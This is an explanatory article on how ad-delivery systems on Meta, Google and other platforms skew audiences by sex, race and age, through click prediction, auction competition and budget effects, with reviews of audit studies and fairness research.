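Lookalike audiences are still available for ads outside the restricted categories. A university can upload a list of its current students, for example, and advertise a course to people who resemble them. In September 2025 Meta began blocking source lists that suggest a health condition or financial status, such as "diabetes" or "high income". A list of students would normally pass that check, even if nearly all the students were men.

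### When the platform widens the audience itself

If an advertiser's goal is clicks, website conversions or one of about 20 others, Meta may now show the ad to people outside the chosen interests or lookalike audience when it expects more results at a lower cost. Meta's *Advantage Targeting*, updated in June 2026, lists this expansion as enforced for those goals. The expansion does not override the advertiser's choices of location, age, gender or exclusions.

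A second tool, Advantage+ audience, goes further. The advertiser can suggest an age range, but according to Meta, the only firm age limit it can set is a minimum between 18 and 25. A 60-year-old may therefore see an ad with a suggested age range of 25 to 35. *Does Meta Want Audience Suggestions?*, by the advertising consultant Jon Loomer, reports that Meta used to promise to prioritize people who matched the suggestions before searching more widely. Meta now says only that it will also reach people beyond the suggested lists, ages, genders and interests.

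Many advertisers will use the tool without choosing it. Since May 2025, it has been on by default for new ads that software places through the latest version of Meta's system, if their audiences are default or loosely defined (Meta, 2025). Advertisers can opt out. Meta (2025) explained to developers in June that the default settings include leaving age, gender and interests unchanged. Meta once barred the tool from housing, job and credit ads, but Jon Loomer's *Special Ad Categories and Algorithmic Targeting* reports that it is now on by default for them too.

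Loomer doubts that widening an audience could discriminate, and expects it to do the opposite. He may be right about some ads. If an employer's criteria select 100,000 people who are 80% male, and Meta adds another 100,000 who are half women, the combined audience is 65% male. But Meta adds people because it expects them to respond at low cost, not to balance the audience. If they resemble the people who have already clicked, they may also be 80% male, and the wider audience will be as skewed as the original.

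Automatic expansion also makes skew harder to define. Imana and colleagues report that Meta's 2022 settlement uses the eligible audience, which depends on the advertiser's criteria, as its baseline. When those criteria are only suggestions, it isn't clear whether the baseline should be the people the advertiser asked for or everyone the platform would consider. The people who see an ad could closely match one baseline and differ greatly from the other.

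No published audit appears to have measured whether Advantage+ audience increases or reduces skew. The tests of lookalike audiences date from 2019 to 2021 and used fixed source lists, so their results may not apply to it. An outsider could run the same ad with the tool on and off and compare the viewers' age and sex in Meta's reports. Race would be harder to test, because the overlap method needs an audience whose members are fixed before the ad runs.

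## How does a system learn from past behaviour to show an ad to one group?

The estimated action rate strongly affects who in the eligible audience sees an ad. The model that calculates it learns from records of past ads. Each record contains what the platform knew about the user and the ad, and whether the user clicked.

During training, the model produces a probability for each record, and the training software adjusts the model to bring its probabilities closer to what happened. A common measure of error is log loss, where p is the predicted probability of a click:

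> loss = −log(p) if the user clicked, or −log(1 − p) if the user did not

A model that can't tell a set of users apart minimises its total loss by predicting the share of them who clicked. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 men and 16 of every 1,000 women who saw earlier ads for forestry work clicked on them. A model that can distinguish the two groups, even indirectly through their page likes, will predict click rates of about 2.0% for men and 1.6% for women.

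The system predicts conversions, such as job applications or sales, in the same way as it predicts clicks. Conversions are closer to what an advertiser wants, but they are rarer. If 2% of viewers click and 5% of those apply, 100,000 impressions produce 2,000 clicks but only 100 applications to learn from.

A new ad has no record of how people responded to it, so the model has to start from responses to ads with a similar image, text or destination. If men and women responded differently to those ads, the model can predict the same difference for the new ad before anyone has seen it.

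### How the auction enlarges a small difference

Suppose an employer bids $2 per click for a new forestry ad, and the system predicts click rates of 2.0% for men and 1.6% for women. Leaving aside the quality score, the ad is worth $0.040 in an auction for a man and $0.032 in an auction for a woman. If a rival ad is worth $0.035 in every auction, the forestry ad is shown only to men, even though the predictions differ by just four clicks per 1,000 impressions.

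In real auctions, rival ads vary in value. If their values are spread evenly between $0.025 and $0.045, the ad wins 75% of the auctions for men and 35% of those for women. With equal numbers of men and women, the audience is 68% male. Women's predicted click rate is 80% of men's, but women are only 47% as likely as men to see the ad.

If the values of the rival ads are instead spread evenly from zero to $0.080, the ad wins 50% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women, the same ratio as between the predictions. The auction therefore enlarges a difference most when many rival ads are worth about as much as this one.

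### Four faults in the record

The hardest fault to fix is that past behaviour reflects existing inequality. If women click less on forestry ads because few of them have worked in forestry, the lower prediction for them is accurate, and more data will only make it more precise. *Into the Unknown* lists unequal engagement among the main causes of skew, along with predicted relevance and competition. It also notes that when groups respond at different rates, showing them an ad equally would somewhat reduce the platform's performance, even if its predictions were perfect. A platform therefore has a commercial reason not to correct this fault.

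Clicks are also a poor measure of suitability. Suppose 5% of the men who click on the forestry ad are qualified for the job, compared with 10% of the women who do. On average, showing the ad to 1,000 men produces 20 clicks and one qualified candidate, while showing it to 1,000 women produces 16 clicks and 1.6 qualified candidates. A platform that maximises clicks will favour men, even though showing the ad to women would produce more qualified candidates.

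*Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues, 2022) cites press reports of a similar mismatch. When Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok, advertised in the United States with pictures of young women, Facebook showed the ads disproportionately to middle-aged men, presumably because they responded most. Scammers have also relied on delivery systems to find the people most likely to fall for their scams.

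A group with fewer records gets less reliable predictions. Suppose men and women would both click on the forestry ad 2% of the time, and the platform estimates each group's rate only from clicks on this ad. At a bid of $2 per click, the ad needs an estimated rate of at least 1.75% to match the rival ad's $0.035 per view. If 20,000 people in a group have seen the ad, the chance that the estimate will fall below that level by bad luck is about 0.5%. With 2,000 viewers the chance is about 19%, and with 200 it is 43%. A real system would also use data from similar ads, which makes the estimates steadier but brings in any inequality in those records.

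Missing data can coincide with disadvantage. Google can't infer a gender for some users, and *Into the Unknown* notes that these users are more likely to be non-binary or to have left few traces online, which is associated with lower socioeconomic status. A prediction model probably also has less data on many of them.

The platform gets no clicks from people who never see an ad, so if it underestimated how likely they were to click, it may never correct the estimate.

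### The feedback loop, round by round

Suppose again that men and women would both click on the forestry ad 2% of the time, but the platform starts with estimates learned from older ads, 2.0% for men and 1.6% for women. The strongest rival is always worth $0.035.

In the first round, the ad wins 10,000 auctions for men and none for women. About 200 men click. The platform adds 10,000 records to its data, all of them about men.

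In the second round, the new records confirm the estimate for men. The platform has no new records for women, so their estimate stays at 1.6% and the ad again loses every auction for them. The same happens in the third round. By then the platform has 20,000 records from this ad and can predict men's clicks very accurately, but its estimate for women is still wrong.

An estimate that is too high is soon corrected. If the platform had started with 2.4% for women, the ad would have won their auctions, and their clicks would soon have brought the estimate down to 2.0%. Bad luck with a small group can do lasting harm because an estimate that is too low can stop the ad from being shown to that group, which leaves the platform with no new data to correct it.

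The loop also weakens when a group is only partly excluded. In the earlier example with varied rivals, the ad won 35% of the auctions for women. The women who saw it would click 2% of the time, which would gradually raise the estimated click rate for women. A platform can make the same correction deliberately by sometimes showing an ad to people it expects not to click, although this loses some clicks in the short run.

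In this example the loop preserves an error without making it larger. The error could grow if people's behaviour changed in response. Women who never see ads for forestry jobs may be less likely to train for one, or to click on an ad when it does appear. The low estimate would then become accurate, partly because the system had acted on it.

### Names and arrest records

An early study of unequal ad delivery concerned the wording of ads. Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, searched for 2,184 full names on Google and on the Reuters website, which also carried Google's ads. Each first name was one that American parents had given mostly to black babies or mostly to white babies. Many searches brought up ads for Instant Checkmate, a company that sold public records. Some were neutral, but others put the person's name beside the word "Arrested?".

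On the Reuters site, about 60% of the company's ads for black-identifying names suggested an arrest, compared with 48% for white-identifying names. Individual names differed much more, with 86% for DeShawn and 25% for Emma, though Dustin, a mostly white name, was at 81%. The wording did not depend on whether the company had an arrest record for that name. Sweeney's name produced an arrest ad although the company had no arrest record for her. Searches for three women called Jill produced neutral ads although it had arrest records under all three names.

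On Google's own site, the wording differed less because about 90% of the company's ads there suggested an arrest. The larger difference was in how often its ads appeared, with Black-identifying names accounting for 366 of the 432 ads.

Google allowed an advertiser to supply several texts for the same search. It gave them equal weight at first, then showed a text more often as it attracted more clicks. Sweeney suggested that people might have clicked on arrest ads more often when the name sounded black. Their prejudice would then have led the system to show arrest ads more often for those names, without any data on race. Sweeney left the cause open. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, might instead have supplied more arrest texts for those names, though it denied this, or Google's method of storing ads for quick delivery might have played a part.

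In *Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning in Digital Search Advertising*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2020) start from the cold-start problem, the difficulty that a system needs feedback from users to learn whether new content engages them. Feedback about a group arrives more slowly if the group is rarer in the population, and this alone could produce unequal results, even without prejudiced clicks. Lambrecht and Tucker developed the argument by returning to the setting that Sweeney had studied.

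Suppose people dislike arrest ads equally for all names and click on the neutral text more often. The system soon has enough clicks to drop the arrest text for a name with 10,000 searches, but it may still be showing both texts about equally for a name with 100. If black-identifying names are searched less often, arrest ads will keep appearing for them longer.

If users' prejudice causes the gap, it should widen as clicks accumulate, whereas if slow learning causes it, the gap should narrow as the system eventually gathers enough data about the rarer names too. Sweeney's totals for each name are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

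### Testing the content of an ad

Ali and colleagues tried to separate the platform's contribution to an ad's skewed audience from the advertiser's. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads, grouped so that the ads in each group differed in only one feature. The ads in a group ran at the same time, typically for six hours, and had the same budget, usually $20 a day, except in a separate test that varied the budget to study competition. They collected Facebook's figures on each ad's audience every two minutes.

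The researchers made 20 lists, each of a million random North American phone numbers, and used different lists for different ads so that their own ads wouldn't bid against one another. Facebook matched about 220,000 users to each list. They also repeated some tests with all adult US users as the audience and saw similar effects.

Facebook's reports left out race, so the researchers inferred it from viewers' locations. They used North Carolina's voter files to build an audience of white voters from one set of regions and black voters from another, then counted viewers in the first set as white and those in the second as black. They also built an audience with the regions reversed, to check that the regions weren't causing the difference. About 10% of the people reached were outside both sets of regions, so the researchers couldn't infer their race.

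Researchers compared an ad about bodybuilding with an ad about cosmetics. On average, the bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75% male and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90% female. To find out which part mattered, the researchers reduced both ads to a blank image and a link. The audiences were then much closer, at 48% and 40% male. Restoring the headline and text made little difference, but restoring the image brought back the full skew.

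Ads that combined the image for one product with the text for the other reached audiences in between. An ad with a bodybuilding image and cosmetics text reached nearly equal numbers of men and women. An ad with a cosmetics image and bodybuilding text still reached more women than men, so the image mattered most, but it wasn't the only influence.

An ad's content also affected the racial makeup of its audience. The researchers targeted ads for three lists of the previous year's best albums at the same group of black and white voters. The people reached were 45% white for the general list, 80% for the country list, and 13% for the hip-hop list. Most people would see little harm in this result, which may simply reflect musical taste, but the same process is much harder to defend when it determines who sees a job ad.

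### Images that people could not see

The skew in these results was there from the start of the campaign, before many people could have reacted to the ads, so the feedback loop probably did not cause it. The loop would have needed some early reactions to learn from, such as a few men clicking on the bodybuilding ad, before Facebook showed the ad to more men.

To test this further, the researchers swapped the two images after the ads had run for six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women had reversed. Men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly, so viewers' reactions were unlikely to explain the reversal.

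The strongest test used images that people could not see. The researchers chose five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made a 98% transparent copy of each. The copies looked like blank white squares on Facebook, which the researchers confirmed by showing the ads to themselves, but a computer could still read the picture from the file. They ran the visible and transparent versions alongside five blank images, with the same text and link on every ad.

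The transparent images still affected who saw the ads. When the ads targeted the phone-number audiences, 43% of the people reached by the "male" transparent images were men, compared with 39% for the "female" ones. The gap was wider when the ads targeted all US users: 58% compared with 44%. The transparent images reached about the same proportions of men as their visible counterparts.

People looking at identical white squares had no reason to react differently to them. The result therefore suggests that software classified the images automatically, and that the delivery system used the classification before any user had responded. Ali and colleagues did not know how the classifier worked. It might have ignored the transparency setting or detected faint traces left in the nearly white image.

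A system that classifies ads automatically can still learn from past behaviour. If its classifier matches a new ad to older bodybuilding ads, the system can use the records of those ads to make a prediction about the new one. The experiment does rule out the new ad's own viewers as the cause of the difference.

The test also doesn't show which part of the auction was responsible. Facebook displayed the images as blank only when the advertiser's objective was reach, so the researchers could not use clicks as the objective. The skew might have come from the estimated action rate or from Facebook's prediction of how interesting each user would find the ad, which was then part of the quality score.

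### The people in the picture

The bodybuilding and cosmetics images differed in many ways. To isolate the effect of the person pictured, Kaplan and colleagues bought 100 stock photos in 2022, covering five age groups, both sexes, and black and white people. They put each photo in the same ad for career advice. As in the earlier study, they used location to measure the race of the people who saw the ad, this time with black and white voters from Florida and North Carolina. Fewer than 1% of impressions fell outside the two states.

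| Person in the photo | Black share of audience | Female share of audience | Share aged 45 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 73.8% | 53.0% | 78.9% |
| White | 56.3% | 50.8% | 72.2% |
| Male | 65.4% | 53.2% | 72.4% |
| Female | 64.1% | 50.5% | 78.6% |
| Child | 65.1% | 59.4% | 72.5% |
| Teenager | 61.4% | 48.2% | 75.6% |
| Young or other adult | 65.1% | 50.5% | 70.5% |
| Middle-aged | 66.4% | 50.2% | 78.2% |
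| Elderly | 65.8% | 52.4% | 80.5% |

The race of the person pictured had the clearest effect. A photo of a black person raised the black share of the audience by about 18 percentage points, after controlling for the person's age and sex.

Overall, pictures of women did not reach more women than pictures of men did, partly because Facebook showed many pictures of younger women to men aged 55 and over. When the researchers excluded older users from the audience, pictures of women reached more women. A delivery system that predicted engagement could produce this pattern, but one that only matched people to pictures of people like them would not.

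Stock photos also differ in clothing, lighting and expression. The researchers therefore used an image generator, StyleGAN 2, to create faces and change their apparent race, sex or age while keeping the rest of the picture nearly the same. The control was imperfect because making a face look female also tended to broaden its smile. Ads with black adult faces reached an audience that was 81% black on average, compared with 50% for ads with white adult faces.

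Finally, the researchers placed the adult faces over backgrounds for 11 kinds of job. The audience for the lumber job ad was 55% black when it pictured a black man and 28% black when it pictured a white man. Across all 11 jobs, picturing a black person raised the black share of the audience by an average of 10.5 percentage points. The sex of the person pictured had no significant effect on the proportions of men and women in the audience, but those proportions varied widely between jobs.

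Because the race of the people pictured in an ad affects who sees it, an employer that wants more black applicants can choose pictures that tend to reach them, even though it can't target them directly. The same effect makes it riskier to use pictures of white people by default. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people from minorities respond less to such ads, and their own results suggest that black users are also less likely to see them.

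### The pictures employers choose

Many employers use stereotyped pictures. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (Rao and Korolova, 2023) examined ads for lorry drivers and nurses in Facebook's public Ad Library in January 2023. Of the 159 lorry-driver advertisers whose ads pictured people doing the job, 90 (57%) showed only men. Of the 259 nurse advertisers, 108 (42%) showed only women. Five lorry-driver advertisers showed only women, and four nurse advertisers showed only men.

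Some of this is unavoidable when an advertiser uses a single picture. Among lorry-driver advertisers with at least 15 different images, only 4 of 29 showed men alone. In a closer look at 22 of these advertisers, the researchers found that 83% of the pictures of people showed men. That is higher than men's share of the general population but lower than their 92% share of US lorry drivers.

Rao and Korolova argue that ad delivery can greatly amplify a slight racial imbalance in the pictures used in ads. They imagine an employer running 100 lumber ads, 51 with a white man and 49 with a black man. Using the results from Kaplan and colleagues, they calculate that the audience would be 58.77% white and 41.23% black, so a difference of 2 points in the pictures becomes a difference of about 17.5 points in the audience.

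This example overstates the effect of the pictures. An ad with a white man reached an audience that was 72% white, and one with a black man reached an audience that was 45% white. An even split of 50 pictures each would give an audience that was 58.5% white. Replacing one picture of a black man with one of a white man adds only 0.27 points, and the rest of the imbalance would exist without that change. A more lopsided choice of pictures has a larger effect. If every picture showed a white man, the audience would be 72% white, 13.5 points more than with an even split.

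The survey of lorry drivers and nurses counted the men and women pictured in job ads, but Kaplan and colleagues found that the pictured person's sex had no significant effect on the delivery of such ads. All-male pictures may still discourage women from clicking or applying, which could lower the system's later predictions of how likely women are to respond. The survey could not measure any of these effects because the Ad Library didn't report how many people saw each job ad or who they were.

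Employers can change the pictures in their ads quickly. In 2021, women made up 28% of the people in technician ads from the recruitment site Monster, but a year later they made up 67%. By then, most of Monster's ads used a single picture of a mixed group. Kaplan and colleagues tested only individual faces, so their results don't show how a delivery system would treat an ad showing a group.

### What carries over to newer systems

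The experiments on images date from 2019 and 2022, and Facebook's ranking models have changed since. Meta's current model, GEM, still learns from ad content and past engagement, so it could have the same kinds of faults, though the effects may be much larger or smaller.

*Into the Unknown* provides more recent evidence from Google Search. Between April and November 2024, a US state agency advertised help for people starting businesses and wanted to reach men and women equally. Among users whose gender Google had inferred, the ads consistently reached more men. This could be because Google's system predicted that women would be less interested, or because advertisers competed more to reach them. The audience figures alone do not show which was responsible.

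AI image generators could be another source of stereotyped pictures in ads. Rao and Korolova cite research by Luccioni and colleagues, who found that image generators depicted dental assistants almost exclusively as women, and directors and chief executives almost exclusively as men. Newer generators may produce different results, but an employer who accepts the first picture such a tool produces could end up with a stereotyped ad without meaning to.

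## How can competition between advertisers skew an ad's audience?

An ad's audience can skew towards men even when the platform predicts that men and women are equally likely to respond. Suppose a job ad is worth $0.040 in every auction, while the strongest rival ad is worth $0.050 in auctions for women and $0.030 in auctions for men. The job ad wins only the auctions for men, so its audience is entirely male.

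*Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of two advertisers with similar bids and budgets. One sells clothing and targets only women, while the other advertises a job and targets everyone. The clothing ad wins some of the ad slots shown to women but none of those shown to men, so the job ad reaches disproportionately few women. Researchers call this a competitive spillover, because one advertiser's choices affect who sees another advertiser's ad.

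The job ad would reach some women if rival ads varied more in value. If those values are spread evenly between $0.030 and $0.070 for women and between $0.010 and $0.050 for men, the job ad wins 25% of the auctions for women and 75% of those for men. With equal numbers of men and women, its audience is 75% male.

### Spending a fixed budget

Now suppose the employer has a budget of $30 a day, sets no cap on bids and asks the platform for as many views as possible. A view by a man costs $0.030 and a view by a woman costs $0.050. The budget would buy 1,000 views by men but only 600 by women, so the platform buys views by men for as long as it can find them.

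If only 800 men are available that day, the platform spends $24 on them and the remaining $6 on 120 women, so the audience is 87% male. With a budget of $60, it would still spend $24 on the 800 men, but the remaining $36 would reach 720 women, and the audience would be 53% male.

If the platform raises its bids only as far as it must to spend the budget, it mostly wins the cheap auctions, which in this example are those for men. This can happen without the platform knowing anyone's sex.

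Nasr and Tschantz (2019) point out in *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions* that dividing the money equally between the sexes would not produce an equal audience either. At these prices, $30 for each sex buys 1,000 views by men and 600 by women. *Into the Unknown* found a milder version of this on Google Search in early 2025, when the state agency that was advertising help for new businesses ran separate ads for men and women. In the campaigns that sought clicks, men accounted for 49.9% of the spending but 52.2% of the impressions, so an impression cost about 10% more for a woman than for a man. Google charges by the click, so this difference could reflect click rates as well as rival bids.

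### A careers ad in 191 countries

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) studied a Facebook ad for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A small careers website ran a separate campaign for the ad in each of 191 countries, targeting men and women over 18. It bid at most 20 cents per click at first, then raised the limit in 29 countries where too few people had seen the ad after a week.

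Men received 56% of the impressions and women 44%. Women who saw the ad also tended to see it more often, so the gap in people reached was wider. Yet women's average click rate was higher, at 0.167% compared with 0.131% for men. If Facebook predicted those rates correctly, the ad was worth 27% more in an auction to show it to a woman than to a man, so something else must have outweighed that advantage.

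Lambrecht and Tucker rejected the explanation that the system had learned to avoid women because they clicked less. The click rates support this conclusion but don't prove it, because Facebook chose which women saw the ad. If it picked the women most likely to click, their click rate would be higher than for women in general. The researchers also asked 152 Americans how likely they would be to click on the ad, and men and women gave nearly the same answers.

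They also rejected the idea that Facebook had too few women to show the ad to. In the United States, women made up 54% of users and were more active than men. Facebook estimated that an ad aimed at Americans interested in science or engineering could reach 33 million women and 26 million men.

The worldwide figures are less clear. Women made up 59% of active users but only 44% of profiles. They also accounted for 44% of the ad's impressions, so the audience was not skewed relative to profiles. Neither figure is a good baseline, because the website stopped each campaign after a few thousand views, which gave small countries much more weight than their populations would. The number of active men and women in each country would be a better baseline, but the analysis did not include it.

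The system might also have learned from local prejudice. Lambrecht and Tucker compared countries using World Bank data on women's employment, women's education, sex equality and national income. None of these measures was significantly related to the gap between the numbers of men and women reached. However, much of the data was missing, and they grouped countries without data with those that scored low. When they counted impressions instead of people, the gap was larger in countries where more women worked and smaller in countries where more women had secondary education.

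The remaining possible explanation was that women cost more to reach. The website paid an average of 12.1 cents per click for both sexes, but this average includes only the clicks it bought. It had set the same maximum bid for everyone, so it would have lost the more expensive auctions. Lambrecht and Tucker therefore collected the bids that Facebook recommended for reaching each group. These averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women.

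The price difference varied by age. The last column below comes from the study's rounded estimates.

| Age | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Extra impressions for men | Extra recommended bid for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% | 1 cent |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% | 12 cents |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% | 10 cents |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% | 3 cents |
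| 55 and over | 401,925 | 329,924 | 22% | 8 cents |

Between the ages of 25 and 44, women were much more expensive to advertise to than men and saw far fewer ads, as the price explanation predicts. But price differences only loosely match the gaps in impressions. Women aged 45 to 54 cost only slightly more to reach than men, yet their gap was among the largest.

The researchers then ran similar ads in the United States on three other platforms. Women received 14% of the impressions on Instagram, 44% on Twitter and, among users of known gender, 41% on Google's display network. On Instagram, a click from a woman cost $1.74 and a click from a man $0.95, but men also clicked more than twice as often, so predicted interest may have contributed to the skew. Twitter's figures don't support the price explanation, because the campaign spent less per thousand impressions on women (about 59 cents) than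 on men (71 cents), although Twitter charged for engagement rather than impressions.

Lambrecht and Tucker could not see rival bids or the workings of the auction, and they describe their evidence on competition as "suggestive rather than conclusive". That seems right, because the study shows that women were generally more expensive to reach, but not how much of the gap the higher price caused.

### Changing only the budget

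Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation more directly. They ran identical Facebook ads with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50, with several copies at each level. They did this once targeting all US users and once targeting their lists of random phone numbers.

The audience went from more than 55% male at very low budgets to less than 45% male at high budgets, close to men's 46% share of US Facebook users. The correlation between budget and the proportion of men was −0.88 for all US users and −0.73 for the phone-number lists (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship).

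The ads in this test differed only in budget. They had the same image, text, link and targeting, so Facebook's initial prediction for a given user should have been the same for every ad. The proportion of women rose with the budget, as in the example where $60 reached women whom $30 could not. If men and women had cost the same to reach, a larger budget should have bought a larger audience with roughly the same proportions.

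The researchers did not observe rival bids, so they inferred from how the audience changed that women cost more to reach. Ads with larger budgets also got more clicks, which could have changed Facebook's later predictions, but the test was not designed to measure this.

Competition can't explain all the skew that Ali and colleagues found. Their job ads ran at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so they faced the same rivals, but lumber ads reached mostly men and supermarket ads mostly women. In these experiments, an ad's content affected the proportion of men far more than its budget, which shifted it by about ten percentage points.

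### Which group costs more

Women do not always cost more to reach than men. *Pricing Power in Advertising Markets* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and colleagues, 2024) found that American television advertisers paid more to reach men and younger viewers. On Facebook, older users were the most expensive. In a 2017 campaign for the charity GiveDirectly, an impression cost about 3.4 times as much for the oldest group as for the youngest. In a separate 2018 campaign, the ratio was about 1.8.

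The researchers attribute this to how easily advertisers can reach each group elsewhere. An advertiser gains most from the first time a person sees its ad. Someone who watches a lot of television will probably see the ad on another channel, so no single channel can charge much for showing it to them. Young people watch less television, so advertisers pay more to reach them there. But they use more social media sites, so reaching them on Facebook costs less.

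A job ad with a small budget could therefore miss older people on Facebook even if nobody set an age limit. Lambrecht and Tucker found no clear overall difference in price by age, but they used recommended bids from many countries, whereas Gentzkow and colleagues used prices advertisers actually paid in the United States.

### Fair advertisers, unfair result

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, prove that advertisers who each behave fairly can produce an unfair result when they compete. They use a definition called individual fairness, under which an advertiser must treat two people similarly if they are similar in the ways that matter for its ad:

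> |p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Here p(u) and p(v) are the probabilities that the advertiser bids for person u and for person v. D(u, v) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the two people differ in ways relevant to that ad. For a job ad, it might measure a difference in qualifications.

Suppose Anna and Ben are equally qualified for a job, so their difference for the job ad is 0. The employer bids for each of them 80% of the time. A household goods company bids for Anna 60% of the time and for Ben 10% of the time, because Anna is much more likely to buy its products. If their difference for the company's ad is at least 0.5, both advertisers are fair under the definition.

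There is only one ad slot, and the household goods company wins whenever both advertisers bid. Anna sees the job ad only when the company does not bid and the employer does, which happens 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. Ben, who is equally qualified, sees it 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two kinds of ad, some pair of fair advertisers will produce an unfair result, whatever rule the platform uses to choose between them. The proof assumes that the advertisers decide separately, that only one ad can fill the slot, and that each ad has an agreed measure of which people are similar, which must distinguish between at least some people.

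The theorem does not mean that every pair of fair advertisers will produce an unfair outcome. If the household goods company had bid for Anna and Ben equally often, both would have had the same chance of seeing the job ad. Dwork and Ilvento argue that unfair combinations are nevertheless common in practice, citing Lambrecht and Tucker's findings. They accept that people may disagree about whether it is fair for a household goods company to bid more for women, but they see a clear justification for doing so when the product is maternity clothes.

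Their simple remedy is to choose an advertiser at random before anyone bids. If the chosen advertiser does not want to show its ad to that user, the slot stays empty. With equal odds for the two advertisers, Anna and Ben would each see the job ad 40% of the time. But Anna would see an ad of either kind only 70% of the time, down from 92%, and Ben only 45%, down from 82%.

*Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) reports that when some users attract more competition than others, no method of allocating ads can both guarantee fairness for every kind of ad and produce good results overall. In some cases, the fair allocation is worse for every user than one that breaks the fairness rule.

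### Who causes the skew?

Nasr and Tschantz call this kind of outcome "emergent discrimination". They discuss an earlier experiment in which Google showed an ad for a career coaching service to simulated men more often than to simulated women. Google suggested that the coaching service might have targeted both sexes equally while other advertisers focused on women. Those advertisers might have been selling makeup, and many people think it is acceptable to aim makeup ads at women.

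In that case, no single advertiser caused the skew. The makeup company had an ordinary commercial reason to target women and could not know which ads it was displacing. The coaching service tried to reach everyone, and the platform applied the same auction rule to both advertisers. A change by any of the three could have reduced the skew.

Facebook had more information than the advertisers. When Lambrecht and Tucker ran their study, it showed advertisers an average recommended bid for their whole audience, so an employer would not have noticed that women cost more to reach unless it looked up each group separately. Facebook could see all the bids and change the auction, so it was in the best position to prevent the skew, even though it had not decided how much reaching women was worth to other advertisers.

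Inspecting the platform's code might not reveal the problem. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that a regulator would probably find only a system designed to keep advertisers' costs down. The skew appears when that system is used in a market where one group costs more to reach.

Market pressure may not correct this skew either. The economist Gary Becker argued that competition could limit discrimination in hiring, because an employer that didn't discriminate could hire people whom others had rejected, and pay them less. But Lambrecht and Tucker point out that in advertising, the group that misses out costs more to reach, so an employer saves money by leaving it out.

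### Why a larger budget may not help

In the first example, the job ad loses the auctions for women because it is worth $0.040 and the rival ad $0.050. If the employer doubles its budget but keeps the same maximum bid, the ad will reach more men but still no women. The larger budgets in Ali and colleagues' test worked better, presumably because they allowed Facebook to bid more.

An advertiser that bids more for women may pay more than each view is worth to it. In an example from Nasr and Tschantz, an advertiser values every view at 20, while its rivals bid 21 for women and 5 for men. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so the advertiser gains 15 on each man it reaches and loses 1 on each woman. If it committed to reaching equal numbers of men and women, it would still gain 14 on each pair, but it would earn more by reaching only men.

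An ad can reach equal numbers of men and women and still miss a group within one of them. Dwork and Ilvento describe a household goods company that bids especially high for new mothers. Suppose there are 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, and 40 of the women are new mothers. A job ad reaches 60 men and 30 women, none of them new mothers. The employer raises its bid for women and now reaches all 60 women who are not new mothers, but the household goods company still outbids it for the other 40. The audience is now half female, yet no new mother has seen the ad. The employer may not notice, because it may have no data on who is a parent and the law may forbid it to collect any.

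### Why a ban on targeting by sex may not help

The bans on targeting by sex cover ads for jobs, housing and credit, but those ads compete with ads for everything else. A makeup company can still target women, which can raise the price an employer pays to reach them.

Extending the ban to all ads would not necessarily remove the price difference. Lambrecht and Tucker found in an online retailer's data that, among people who clicked on its ads, women were more likely than men to put a product in their shopping basket. A platform that predicted sales accurately would give such ads a higher value in auctions to reach women, even if the retailer targeted everyone.

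A ban on targeting job ads by sex can also prevent an advertiser from correcting the skew. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate versions of the careers ad for men and women to control how many of each saw it. Facebook rejected the ads because its rules did not allow job ads to exclude either sex.

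## Why is discrimination hard to detect from outside, and how do auditors measure it?

If a platform never shows a woman an ad for a driving job, she cannot tell from her screen that she missed it. The employer knows the ad ran but receives only totals from the platform. Facebook breaks these down by age, sex and location, but not by race. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) found that LinkedIn's reports covered location, job title, industry and company, but not age or sex.

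Only the platform can see the bids, the predictions and the rival ads. In 2023 Meta introduced a system to reduce skew in US housing ads, but even its official reviewer works from totals that Meta supplies, as Imana and colleagues noted in their 2025 evaluation of the system. Outside auditors therefore have to work from partial evidence, which they collect in four main ways.

| Method | What the auditor can observe | What stays hidden |
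|---|---|---|
| Simulated profiles | Every ad that an invented user receives | How the platform treats real people with long histories |
| Donated data | Ads that volunteers receive | Ads that the platform withheld from them |
| Public ad libraries | The content of many advertisers' ads, with some totals | Who could have seen each ad, and why others didn't |
| Paired-ad audits | Totals for the auditor's own ads | How the platform delivers other advertisers' ads |

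### Simulated users

Researchers can create browser profiles that differ in one respect and record the ads each receives. For *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) wrote a program called AdFisher to do this on a large scale. In May 2014 they ran 1,000 simulated users in batches of ten. On Google's Ad Settings page, the program set the gender of a randomly chosen half to female and the rest to male. All 1,000 visited 100 popular job sites, then collected the ads Google placed on the *Times of India* website.

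The simulated men received ads for a career coaching service that promoted "$200k+" executive jobs 1,852 times. The simulated women received them 318 times.

To check that this was not luck, the researchers used 900 of the profiles to train a classifier, a program that predicted each profile's gender from its ads. It was correct for 93% of the other 100. They then shuffled the gender labels within each batch a million times. The classifier almost never scored as well on the shuffled labels, so chance was a very unlikely explanation.

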